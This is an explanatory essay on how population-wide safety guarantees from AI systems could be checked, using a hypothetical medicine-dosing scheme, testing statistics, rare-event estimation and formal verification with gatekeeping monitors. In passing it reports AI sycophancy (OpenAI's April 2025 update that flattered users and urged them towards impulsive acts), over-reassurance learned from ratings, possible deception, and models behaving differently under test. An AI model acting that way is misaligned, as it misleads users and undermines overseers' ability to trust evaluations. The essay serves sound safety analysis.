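# Whether an AI System's Safety Guarantee for a Whole Population Can Be Trusted, and How It Would Be Verified

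## What a safety guarantee for a whole population claims

A population-wide safety guarantee is a promise that harm to a named population will stay below a stated level, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Regulators of rocket launches and chemical plants have long used such limits. An AI system's developer can promise that the system is safe to use, or the system itself can produce a plan and an assurance that the plan is safe for everyone it affects.

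Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system to design a dosing scheme for a common medicine that 50 million people take. The system returns the scheme with a guarantee of at most one serious harm per million people a year, or 50 a year across the whole population.

### The parts of the promise

The one-sentence promise leaves most of its terms undefined. "Serious harm" could mean death, a hospital stay, or any injury a doctor thinks worth recording. It might cover only patients who got too much of the medicine, or also those who fell ill because they got too little. This choice matters a good deal, because a scheme that halved every dose would do very well if only overdoses counted. "People" could mean the 50 million who take the medicine today or everyone who will take it next year, including kinds of patients who hardly appeared in the system's data.

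A limit on the underlying risk also differs from a limit on the count. If the true risk is exactly one per million and the cases are unrelated, chance alone will push the count above the expected 50 in nearly half of all years, so a ministry that counts 54 harms has not yet shown that the promise was false. The period matters too, because one per million a year is ten per million over a decade. For comparison, Risktec, a risk consultancy, lists one in a million a year as the "broadly acceptable" individual risk in hazardous industries, and one in ten thousand as the most that a member of the public should bear. The comparison is loose, because those criteria concern deaths among people near industrial sites, while the dosing promise concerns serious harm to patients who also benefit from the medicine. It does suggest that the invented figure is strict but not unreasonable.

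The promise may hold only if the medical records are accurate, patients take what the scheme prescribes, and nobody has altered the AI system since the tests. The last condition can fail quickly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks because the models and the software around them keep changing. A ministry could avoid this problem by fixing the scheme as a printed table of doses, but not if the AI set each dose afresh.

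Finally, the ministry has to compare the scheme with what happens now. One harm per million means little until someone has counted the harms that occur when doctors dose by their own judgement. Even if the total falls, some patients may be worse off than before. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, addresses this in its guidance on hazardous sites, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*. Under that guidance, inspectors weigh any risk that a safety measure transfers to other people against the measure's benefits.

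### Average, individual and common-cause risk

Even if the ministry settles all of that, the promise can still be read in three ways, and a scheme can meet the figure on one reading and miss it badly on another. The three invented schemes below each cause about 50 serious harms a year on average.

| How the risk falls | Average harms a year | Yearly risk to the worst-placed patient | A very bad year |
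|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, with unrelated cases | 50 | 1 in a million | about 75 harms |
| Mostly on 500,000 patients with weak kidneys, with unrelated cases | 50 | 80 in a million | about 75 harms |
| Through one shared fault that reaches everyone or no one | 50 | 1 in a million | 50 million harms |

All three schemes meet the guarantee if it limits only the average risk. Under the individual reading, the limit applies to every person, or at least to every subgroup, so the scheme that puts patients with weak kidneys at higher risk fails. Those 500,000 patients suffer 40 of the 50 harms, and the other 49.5 million people suffer the remaining ten.

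The same problem arises in conformal prediction, a statistical method that puts a range around each forecast and guarantees that the range will contain the truth in, say, 90% of cases. The 90% is an average, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the ranges may systematically miss too often in one subgroup and too rarely in another. Exact guarantees for each person are known to be impossible without assumptions about the underlying distribution, so *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) looks for weaker ones that are still useful. The dosing promise has much the same problem, because one patient's year yields one outcome, which is not enough to estimate a risk of one in a million. A promise "for every patient" therefore has to rely on assumptions about which patients resemble each other,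 or else be limited to large named groups. HSE's practical workaround is to assess individual risk for hypothetical people at greatest risk.

The shared-fault scheme passes on both the average and the individual reading, yet it is the scheme most people would least like to live under. It is exposed to a common-cause failure, in which one fault harms many people at once because they all depend on the same system. In almost every year the fault would harm nobody, so the scheme's record would look better than that of the evenly spread scheme. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, written about the risk that a physics experiment might cause a worldwide disaster, explains that expected deaths mislead in such a case because a society that dislikes risk counts the loss of N lives as at least N times as bad as the loss of one. Applied to the medicine, the argument implies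 that people who would refuse a scheme certain to harm 50 patients should refuse at least as firmly one with a one-in-a-million chance of harming 50 million.

Shared faults in medical software do occur, though the best-documented ones are milder than that. SystmOne, a records system for British family doctors, included QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. In April 2016 the supplier, TPP, found that the built-in version was mistranslating some medical codes. According to a notice in Pulse, a magazine for doctors, scores going back to 2009 may have been wrong. Digital Health, in *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), put the number of patients affected at 260,000 to 270,000, across some 2,600 practices. That is only about 100 patients per practice, which may help explain why the error lasted seven years. TPP said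 that most of the errors were too small to change anyone's treatment, and the medicines regulator called the overall risk low.

AI products can spread a fault much faster. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's tests before launch had generally looked good. The company completed the release in two days and began withdrawing the update three days later.

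Researchers call reliance on a single system algorithmic monoculture. The worry, which Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised in 2021 and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises, is that institutions that share a model share its errors, and so lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan are not persuaded that a single algorithm makes it more likely that some people will be shut out of valuable opportunities everywhere. Their doubt offers little reassurance about the dosing scheme, because a patient gets one dose from one system either way, and sharing a system changes how many other patients the same fault reaches.

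American rules for rocket launches set a separate requirement for each reading. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* limits each launch to 0.0001 expected casualties among the general public and to a one-in-a-million risk for any individual member of the public. The operator must also protect against a high-consequence event, for example by using a system that can abort the flight or by showing that any foreseeable failure, if it occurred, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties. A dosing promise modeled on these rules would contain three requirements instead of one.

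It is not always possible to tighten all of them together. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) recounts Keeney's 1980 proof that when individual risks are independent, sharing a fixed total risk more equally necessarily raises the risk of a catastrophe. For example, if one of two patients is certain to be harmed and the other is safe, there is always exactly one victim. If each faces an independent 50% chance of harm, the risk is shared more fairly, but there is a one in four chance that both are harmed. Later work found that the conflict may disappear when the risks are not independent. If a single coin toss decides which patient is harmed, both face equal risk and there are never two victims. A common-cause failure links their risks in the opposite way, so that either both are harmed or neither is.

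### Who is vouching

A developer that vouches for its system knows how it trained the model, what its own tests found and what users have complained about since. It does not know everything its customers will do with the system, and it can miss faults it did not test for. In the 2025 case, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial liked it. A developer also gains from being believed. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which the companies that decide whether a system is too risky to release also compete on speed and market position, and safety teams can be pressured to narrow their scope or sign off early. A false promise also exposes a developer to lawsuits and lost customers, but those come later.

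An AI that vouches for its own plan may have worked through more dosing data than any person could read, and the grounds for its plan may lie in calculations that nobody at the ministry can follow. But its information about the patients comes only from their records, and its explanation of the plan could also be wrong. It has no share price to protect, but its incentives depend on its training, and developers train it partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. OpenAI found that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the flattery in the April update. People like to hear that a plan is safe, so a model trained this way could give too much reassurance without any intention to deceive. Brundage and colleagues expect intentionally deceptive outputs to become a more serious risk as systems grow more capable.

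A promise that the system is safe does not show that a particular plan is safe, because a system with an excellent general record can still produce a bad dosing scheme. A ministry might also accept a scheme from a system it distrusts if its own experts could check the doses directly.

### The vocabulary of checking

NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as proof that a product meets its stated requirements, and validation as evidence that it serves its purpose for users and other stakeholders in the setting where they will use it. For the medicine, verification checks whether serious harms, as the ministry defined them, stay below one per million, and validation checks whether that was the right requirement. A scheme that leaves thousands of patients with too little medicine could pass verification if the ministry's definition didn't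 count that as a serious harm.

In an external audit, people outside the company check a developer's claims using information that isn't public. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the company's practices against independent standards as well, since a company could otherwise limit what they verify by claiming very little. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the dosing example, it would break the one-in-a-million figure into smaller claims, such as that the trial patients resembled the 50 million and that someone would notice a fault and stop the scheme. The safety case would be only as good as the evidence for each claim.

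How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on their access to it. With black-box access, a tester can only put questions to the model and see its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access, since it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. White-box access also exposes the model's internal workings, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers with white-box access can mount stronger attacks on a model and interpret it more thoroughly. It puts training data, documentation and internal test results in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access, whereas Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access. Because usage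 varies, an audit report needs to state exactly what the auditors saw.

### What scale does to a small number

Suppose an AI system fails in one of every ten million conversations, and people have a billion conversations with it a day. It would then fail 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. Both inputs are illustrative, but use on that scale is now plausible. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports the company's own figure for July.

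Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the same calculation with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which gives one harmful output a day on average. They also show how testing can miss a low failure rate. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer when they sampled one answer to each, but 74% produced at least one when they sampled 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that ordinary test sets hold only hundreds to thousands of queries.

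The sum gives only an average. An average of a hundred failures a day could mean about a hundred every day, or years with very few and then one disastrous update. The unit can also mislead. One in ten million sounds ten times stricter than the dosing promise, but it counts conversations, while the dosing promise counts people over a year. If each of the 50 million patients takes one dose a day, the dosing promise allows one serious harm per 365 million doses.

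### Three questions for the evidence

"Safe for everyone" is too vague a claim to test. "At most one serious harm per million people a year" comes closer, but a tester would still need to know which harms count and which of the three readings applies.

Whether anyone but its author can test a safety guarantee depends on both access and understanding. Full access to a dosing plan is of limited use to a ministry whose experts cannot follow it.

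A tester might not report a bad result. Outsiders usually see a developer's private information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence when such assessments happen, what they cover, and whether the results are released.

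## How much testing a numerical guarantee needs

The most direct evidence for the dosing guarantee would be a record of patients who followed the scheme without serious harm. The number of patients needed depends on how often such harms occur for other reasons and on whether a single fault could affect many patients at once.

### The rule of three

Suppose for now that the scheme is the only possible cause of these harms, that one patient's outcome has no bearing on another's, and that every patient runs the same yearly risk, p. The chance that one patient gets through a year unharmed is 1 − p, and the chance that n patients all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean record unlikely, so the ministry can rule out any p that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance, the usual cut-off. The highest risk still compatible with the record is then the p that solves

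(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). The right-hand side is about −3, and for small risks ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The ministry therefore needs about three million person-years without harm to lower the bound to one in a million, where a person-year is one patient followed for one year.

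No ordinary drug trial is nearly that large. Once all 50 million patients were on the scheme, they would provide three million person-years of data in 22 days, but they would already be exposed to the risk, and a harm that takes months to develop would not yet have appeared.

The 95% means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It is easy to misread as the probability that the guarantee is true, which depends on what the ministry had reason to believe before the test.

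A good scheme can easily fail this test. If the true risk were half the promised limit, three million person-years would bring 1.5 harms on average, with only a 22% chance of none. The ministry could allow for a few harms by running a longer test, which would need about 4.7 million person-years if one patient came to harm and 6.3 million if two did.

### Harms with other causes

People who take a common medicine are often ill already. Suppose that one in 1,000 of them would suffer a serious harm in any given year whatever dose they took. A clean record is then out of reach, and the ministry has to compare two groups, or arms, one on the new scheme and one on the old. The number of people needed in each arm is

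n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the yearly risks in the two arms. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.001001, the first factor is about 7.85, the bracket is about 0.002 and the denominator is one in a trillion. The answer is about 16 billion people in each arm, so the whole trial would need nearly four times as many people as are alive.

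In a typical year the 50 million patients would suffer about 50,000 serious harms from other causes. Chance alone could easily move that total by a couple of hundred either way, so nobody could pick out another 50. Larger effects are far easier to detect, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. About 1.6 million people in each arm would be enough to detect one extra harm per 10,000 patients, but that rate is a hundred times the promised limit.

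Better diagnosis would help more than a bigger trial. Suppose doctors had a blood test for harms due to a wrong dose, and it gave a false alarm for only one patient per million a year. The ministry could then detect one extra harm per million patients with about 24 million people in each arm, which would still take nearly all of the 50 million patients.

### Small groups and shared faults

Less testing is needed when there is no background harm, but the amount grows again if the limit has to hold for every group of patients. With 100 groups of 500,000 people, each group needs its own three million harm-free person-years, which means six years without a harm. Even if the true risk were a tenth of the limit, about 26 of the 100 groups would have at least one harm in that time. If the risk in every group were exactly at the limit, about five groups would still have no harms by chance. To be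 95% confident about all 100 groups together, the ministry would want about 15 harm-free years from each.

When risk falls heavily on one group, as it does on patients with weak kidneys, anyone who counted that group separately would notice within a year.

Shared faults are much harder to detect. Without background harm, a scheme that harmed 50 patients every year would be detected within weeks. The shared-fault scheme has the same average but only a one-in-a-million chance each year of harming everyone, so it would almost certainly cause no harm for as long as anyone watched. Because all the patients are exposed to the same fault, ten harm-free years count as only ten trials. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 26%, so the record rules out only a fault with more than a 26% chance of striking in any one year. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million years. It would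 be a mistake to apply the rule of three to the 500 million harm-free person-years in the ten-year record, which would put the risk below six in a billion.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aviation engineers faced similar numbers decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years. Distinguishing this software from software that fails ten times as often, with reasonable error rates, would take 342 years with the same 10,000 copies.

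The requirement was reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The paper also shows that if someone starts with no opinion about the software and then sees it run for t hours without a failure, they should give it a t/(t + s) chance of lasting another s hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program therefore has only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000.

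Butler and Finelli looked for ways around the problem, such as fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, six fixes cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. The trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach was to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is partly because some inputs are difficult for every version.

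This matters for the medicine because the obvious safeguard is to have pharmacists check the AI's doses. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error for one patient in 1,000 each year, and pharmacists miss one such error in 1,000. Then only one patient in a million is harmed each year, and both one-in-1,000 rates are easy to test. But multiplying them is valid only if pharmacists catch the AI's errors at least as well as the test suggested, and records that led the AI into an error may well mislead the pharmacists too. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidance never let anyone assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

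*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how many miles of testing driverless cars would need, based on the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that they do no worse than this would take 275 million miles without a death, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover in 12.5 years. Showing that they are 20% safer would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing a 20% lower injury rate would take only 161 million miles.

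Even these figures are somewhat low, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as exactly known, but it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A ministry would have the same problem if it compared the new scheme with last year's harms instead of with a comparison group observed at the same time. The RAND calculations cover test driving before release, and crash records from fleets already in service are a separate kind of evidence.

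Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheaper computing now lets engineers simulate very long tests. It is still uncertain whether the simulator is accurate and whether the method for deciding which answers were right is reliable. The method for judging answers is the more serious concern in medicine, because an AI could calculate millions of doses overnight, but the calculations alone wouldn't show which doses would hurt someone. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that readers thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000, on what anyone can show about software. They think the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing.

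### What the sums take for granted

Patients' outcomes can also be linked less tightly than in the shared-fault scheme. Suppose harms come in batches of ten because patients at one clinic depend on the same faulty records. A risk of one in a million then means one batch per ten million person-years, so the ministry needs 30 million harm-free person-years instead of three million. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, treats independence as something an assessor can only assume, and derives cautious bounds that don't require it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that failure-free runs can sometimes even lower confidence in a system. This can happen because an unbroken run of successes is also what one would expect if good and bad outcomes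 came in long streaks, and a streak carries less information than the same number of independent trials.

The patients in the record must also resemble the patients the guarantee covers. Suppose a trial left out a group that makes up 2% of the population, and one in 10,000 of them came to harm each year. Those million people would suffer 100 harms a year, twice the limit for the whole country, yet the trial could have recorded no harms. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and then predict its reliability in another. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test creates the same problem, however carefully the ministry chooses the patients.

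Missing detail in logs can also mislead an assessor. Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied safety monitors in driverless cars in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They found that logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively, if they record an error without showing whether the monitor stepped in needlessly or missed a real danger. A log of "wrong doses" that did not separate overdoses from underdoses would have the same problem.

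The AI must also stay the same. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software that the claim covers. If the supplier updated the dosing AI every month, the ministry would need 36 million patients to collect three million person-years before the next version arrived. It could not accept small fixes without retesting either, because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

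Finally, the calculation covers only inputs that arrive by chance. If one patient record in a billion would trigger a lethal dose, random testing will almost certainly miss it and it will hardly ever come up in ordinary use, but an attacker who found it could enter it every day.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testing is rarely the only evidence about a system's failure rate, and Bayesian statistics can combine test results with the other evidence. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then updates those probabilities using the results. But when a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the initial probabilities, and hardly anyone could defend a full set of them.

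Zhao and colleagues ask for much less. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a degree of confidence, θ, that the risk is no higher than some ambitious target, ε. Infinitely many sets of starting beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the guarantee the least support. If the test produces no harms, the worst case puts all of the hopeful belief exactly at ε and all of the doubt just above the promised limit, p. This gives

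confidence in the guarantee = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the medicine, p is one in a million. If the designers aimed for a risk ten times lower, ε is one in ten million, and the formula gives these results.

| Confidence beforehand that the scheme meets the one-in-ten-million target | Harm-free person-years needed for 95% confidence in the guarantee |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
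| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | none |

A ministry that starts out 90% confident needs less than a third of the testing that the rule of three requires, and one that starts at 95% needs none, since it already has the required confidence. This saving is fragile because a single harm during the test can greatly increase the testing needed. The method also requires a floor, the lowest risk that any scheme could achieve. With a floor of one in a billion, one harm raises the requirement in the 90% row from 830,000 person-years to about 7.7 million, because the worst case then places the ministry's 90% confidence at the floor, where even one harm would be very unlikely.

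The argument therefore depends on where the starting confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how similar systems turned out after passing similar checks, and on safety subsystems simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary methods. A fixed cap on every dose would be one such subsystem, though it would not help patients who got too little. A track record is harder to establish. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone with no earlier opinion should put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successful dosing schemes would therefore justify about 92% confidence in the eleventh, if it were the same kind of product. But the ministry would first have to know that each of the ten had met the one-in-ten-million target, and by the rule of three that takes 30 million harm-free person-years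 per scheme.

Zhao and colleagues concede that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing but also states that it is difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Some engineers would drop the numbers because they think they tempt people into self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini disagree because they think it is worth knowing if the calculation shows little ground for confidence in a system before release.

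### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only "harm" or "no harm" leaves out how close each case came to harm. To forecast how language models will behave, Jones and colleagues use this information by calculating the probability that the model will give a forbidden answer to each test query, even if it gave a harmless one when they asked. They convert each probability q into a score, −log(−log q), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, predicts that the top of this plot will be close to a straight line for one common family of distributions. By extending the line, they can test only 1,000 queries and estimate how likely the most dangerous query among, say, 100,000 is to produce a forbidden answer.

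They tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, with computer-generated queries asking how to make dangerous substances. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This accuracy is useful for a developer deciding where to look for problems, but too coarse for the dosing promise, where a tenfold error could mean 500 harms a year instead of 50.

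The largest simulated deployment was 1,000 times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries, but they tested neither that nor what happens when users change their queries or adapt to the model's answers. An objection Butler and Finelli made to earlier reliability models also applies here. Experiments can check a reliability model only where failures are common enough to observe, and there is little reason to assume that it stays accurate where failures are rarer.

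The ministry could borrow the idea by measuring how close each patient's blood level came to a toxic one. This might work for overdoses that build up gradually, but it would not catch a unit error that multiplied a normal dose by 1,000 in one step. Littlewood and Strigini cite such sudden jumps as a reason software is harder to validate than machinery, which engineers can often test under extra strain.

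Other methods make rare outputs more frequent and then correct the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it. They can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They periodically shift sampling effort towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to become harmful, based on the model's internal activity.

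*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, given the steps before, have a one-in-a-million chance of all happening. It also proposes a way to score such estimates, because underestimates can hide real failures and overestimates waste auditors' time.

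*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy. One obstacle is that a tester with only black-box access cannot read the internal activity that Liu and colleagues rely on. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studies this more restricted case.

A larger obstacle for the ministry is that someone has to be able to recognise the kind of output whose frequency these methods estimate. A dose 100 times too high is easy to spot, but if a dose looks reasonable and harms one patient in a million, the ministry again has to count how many patients are harmed.

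## What mathematical and cryptographic proofs can guarantee

A limit of one harm per million people is hard to confirm by testing because each test covers only one case. A mathematical proof can cover every case, including a one-in-a-billion patient record that would trigger a lethal dose. But a proof applies to a mathematical description of the scheme and its patients, and someone has to write that description and show that it is accurate.

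### World model, specification and verifier

The most developed plan for giving AI systems this kind of assurance is "guaranteed safe AI", set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). In this plan, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a specification precisely defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification within the world model. The certificate can be a complete proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The AI can remain a black box because none of its outputs takes effect until the verifier approves it.

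Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't support strong guarantees, and they use bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison somewhat overstates the role of theory, since engineers also had better materials by then and many collapses to learn from.

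The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from assumptions implicit in training data, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models formally derived from the laws of physics. The paper grades verifiers from level 0 to 10, with standardised tests at level 2 and automated attempts to provoke bad behaviour at level 4. Strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

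### The dosing scheme as a theorem

Suppose the medicine works safely when its average level in the blood is between 5 and 20 milligrams per litre. At a steady dose, that level equals the amount absorbed per hour divided by the patient's clearance, which is the volume of blood the body clears of the drug each hour. The scheme aims for a level of 10, so it sets

hourly dose = 10 × measured clearance

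and the patient's actual level is then

blood level = 10 × (measured clearance / true clearance)

The formula for the blood level is the world model, and the range from 5 to 20 is the specification. The verifier can easily prove that if a patient's true clearance is between half and twice the measured value, the level must fall between 5 and 20. This holds for all 50 million patients and anyone who joins them, and proving it requires no trial. A realistic scheme would also account for age, other medicines and many other factors, and its proof might run to thousands of pages, but the result would have the same "if … then" form.

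The proof would not show that the laboratory measured clearance correctly, that a patient's kidneys have not failed since the test, or that the pharmacy dispensed the right tablets. It also would not show that 20 milligrams per litre is a safe limit for every patient. The promised figure of one harm per million people a year doesn't appear in the theorem. To get it, the ministry needs to know how often the theorem's "if" part is false.

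According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a result proved over n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each day is one step, a yearly risk of one in a million requires an ε of about one in 365 million. By the rule of three, establishing that would take about 1.1 billion patient-days without an error, or three million person-years, which is as much testing as the scheme would have needed without a proof.

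In practice the proof would still help. A blood test shows how far a patient's measured clearance was from the true value even when nobody comes to harm, so the ministry could learn about the proof's assumptions from far fewer patients. The proof would also rule out errors in the dosing rule itself. But every patient's dose depends on the same world model, which makes a common-cause failure possible. If the model left out an interaction with a common antibiotic, the verifier would approve the wrong dose for everyone who took both medicines.

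### Objections to the world model

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give certainty about symbols but only estimates about the physical world. In Dickson's view, the dangers people most want to exclude involve systems too complex to model, such as the human body, and even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, noting that physics alone cannot settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

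In a published reply to such critics, supporters say that a model can be cautious without being exact. It might give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, or include everything a person might do without predicting which. The verifier would then have to check every possibility. Such a model doesn't need complete starting conditions. Supporters add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

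The reply is right that a model can be sound without being precise, but an imprecise model can leave the verifier unable to approve anything. If a patient's true clearance could be anywhere from a third of the measured value to three times as much, the blood level could be anywhere from about 3 to 30. Changing the target wouldn't help, because a ninefold spread cannot fit into a fourfold range. The verifier would have to reject every dose, although doctors treat such patients by adjusting the dose after a blood test. The modellers could add those adjustments to the model and try again. It is much less clear that anyone could do the same for an economy or for human psychology, where a model loose enough to be true may be too loose to prove anything useful. Some critics consider the idea vaporware until someone demonstrates it on a problem of that kind.

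Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would be evidence that accurate models are possible. This argument seems weaker, because an AI's ability to predict the world may not come in a form that experts can audit, and a dosing scheme can hurt people without any complicated plan.

They recommend a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. A conditional guarantee is only useful if someone checks the condition, so some critics are too harsh when they say that nobody with a real guarantee would need a monitor. But a monitor can only help if there is some warning before the harm. The backup also has to be safe, and suddenly stopping some medicines would not be safe.

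### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a "vague predicate", meaning that people disagree about whether some cases count as harm. A developer can substitute something measurable, as the dosing theorem does with the average blood level. The substitute may track harm well until a system starts to optimise it. An AI required to keep the average at 10 could put the whole day's dose into one morning tablet. The average would be unchanged, but the level would rise sharply after the tablet and fall too low by night. Adding a limit on the peak would fix this loophole, but developers would still have to look for others.

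In the paper's example of an AI that diagnoses illness, the specification is "precise and effective treatment recommendations" and the world model is "a model of the human body". Both would need far more detail before a verifier could use them. The paper is more convincing on narrow properties, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. The medical equivalent might be a pump that cannot exceed a fixed rate.

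### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, has backed these ideas with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, published in 2024, was to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

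In November 2025 the agency stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems, explaining that it expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon (ARIA, 2025). The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan in May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million has moved to tools for writing and checking proofs, and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

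ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to its web page, eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects, including one on supply chains for medicines, will run to completion. Medical devices and clinical trials are still listed as possible applications, but the programme ends in 2027.

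ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, and nothing it has published suggests that the physical projects failed. But the change leaves the most ambitious claim, that such guarantees can extend to the physical and social world, largely untested. Software is easier to guarantee because people designed the computer it runs on and documented how it should behave. Ammann points to an American defence programme in which verified components, including an operating system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers, in one case on a helicopter with people on board.

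### What Rice's theorem rules out

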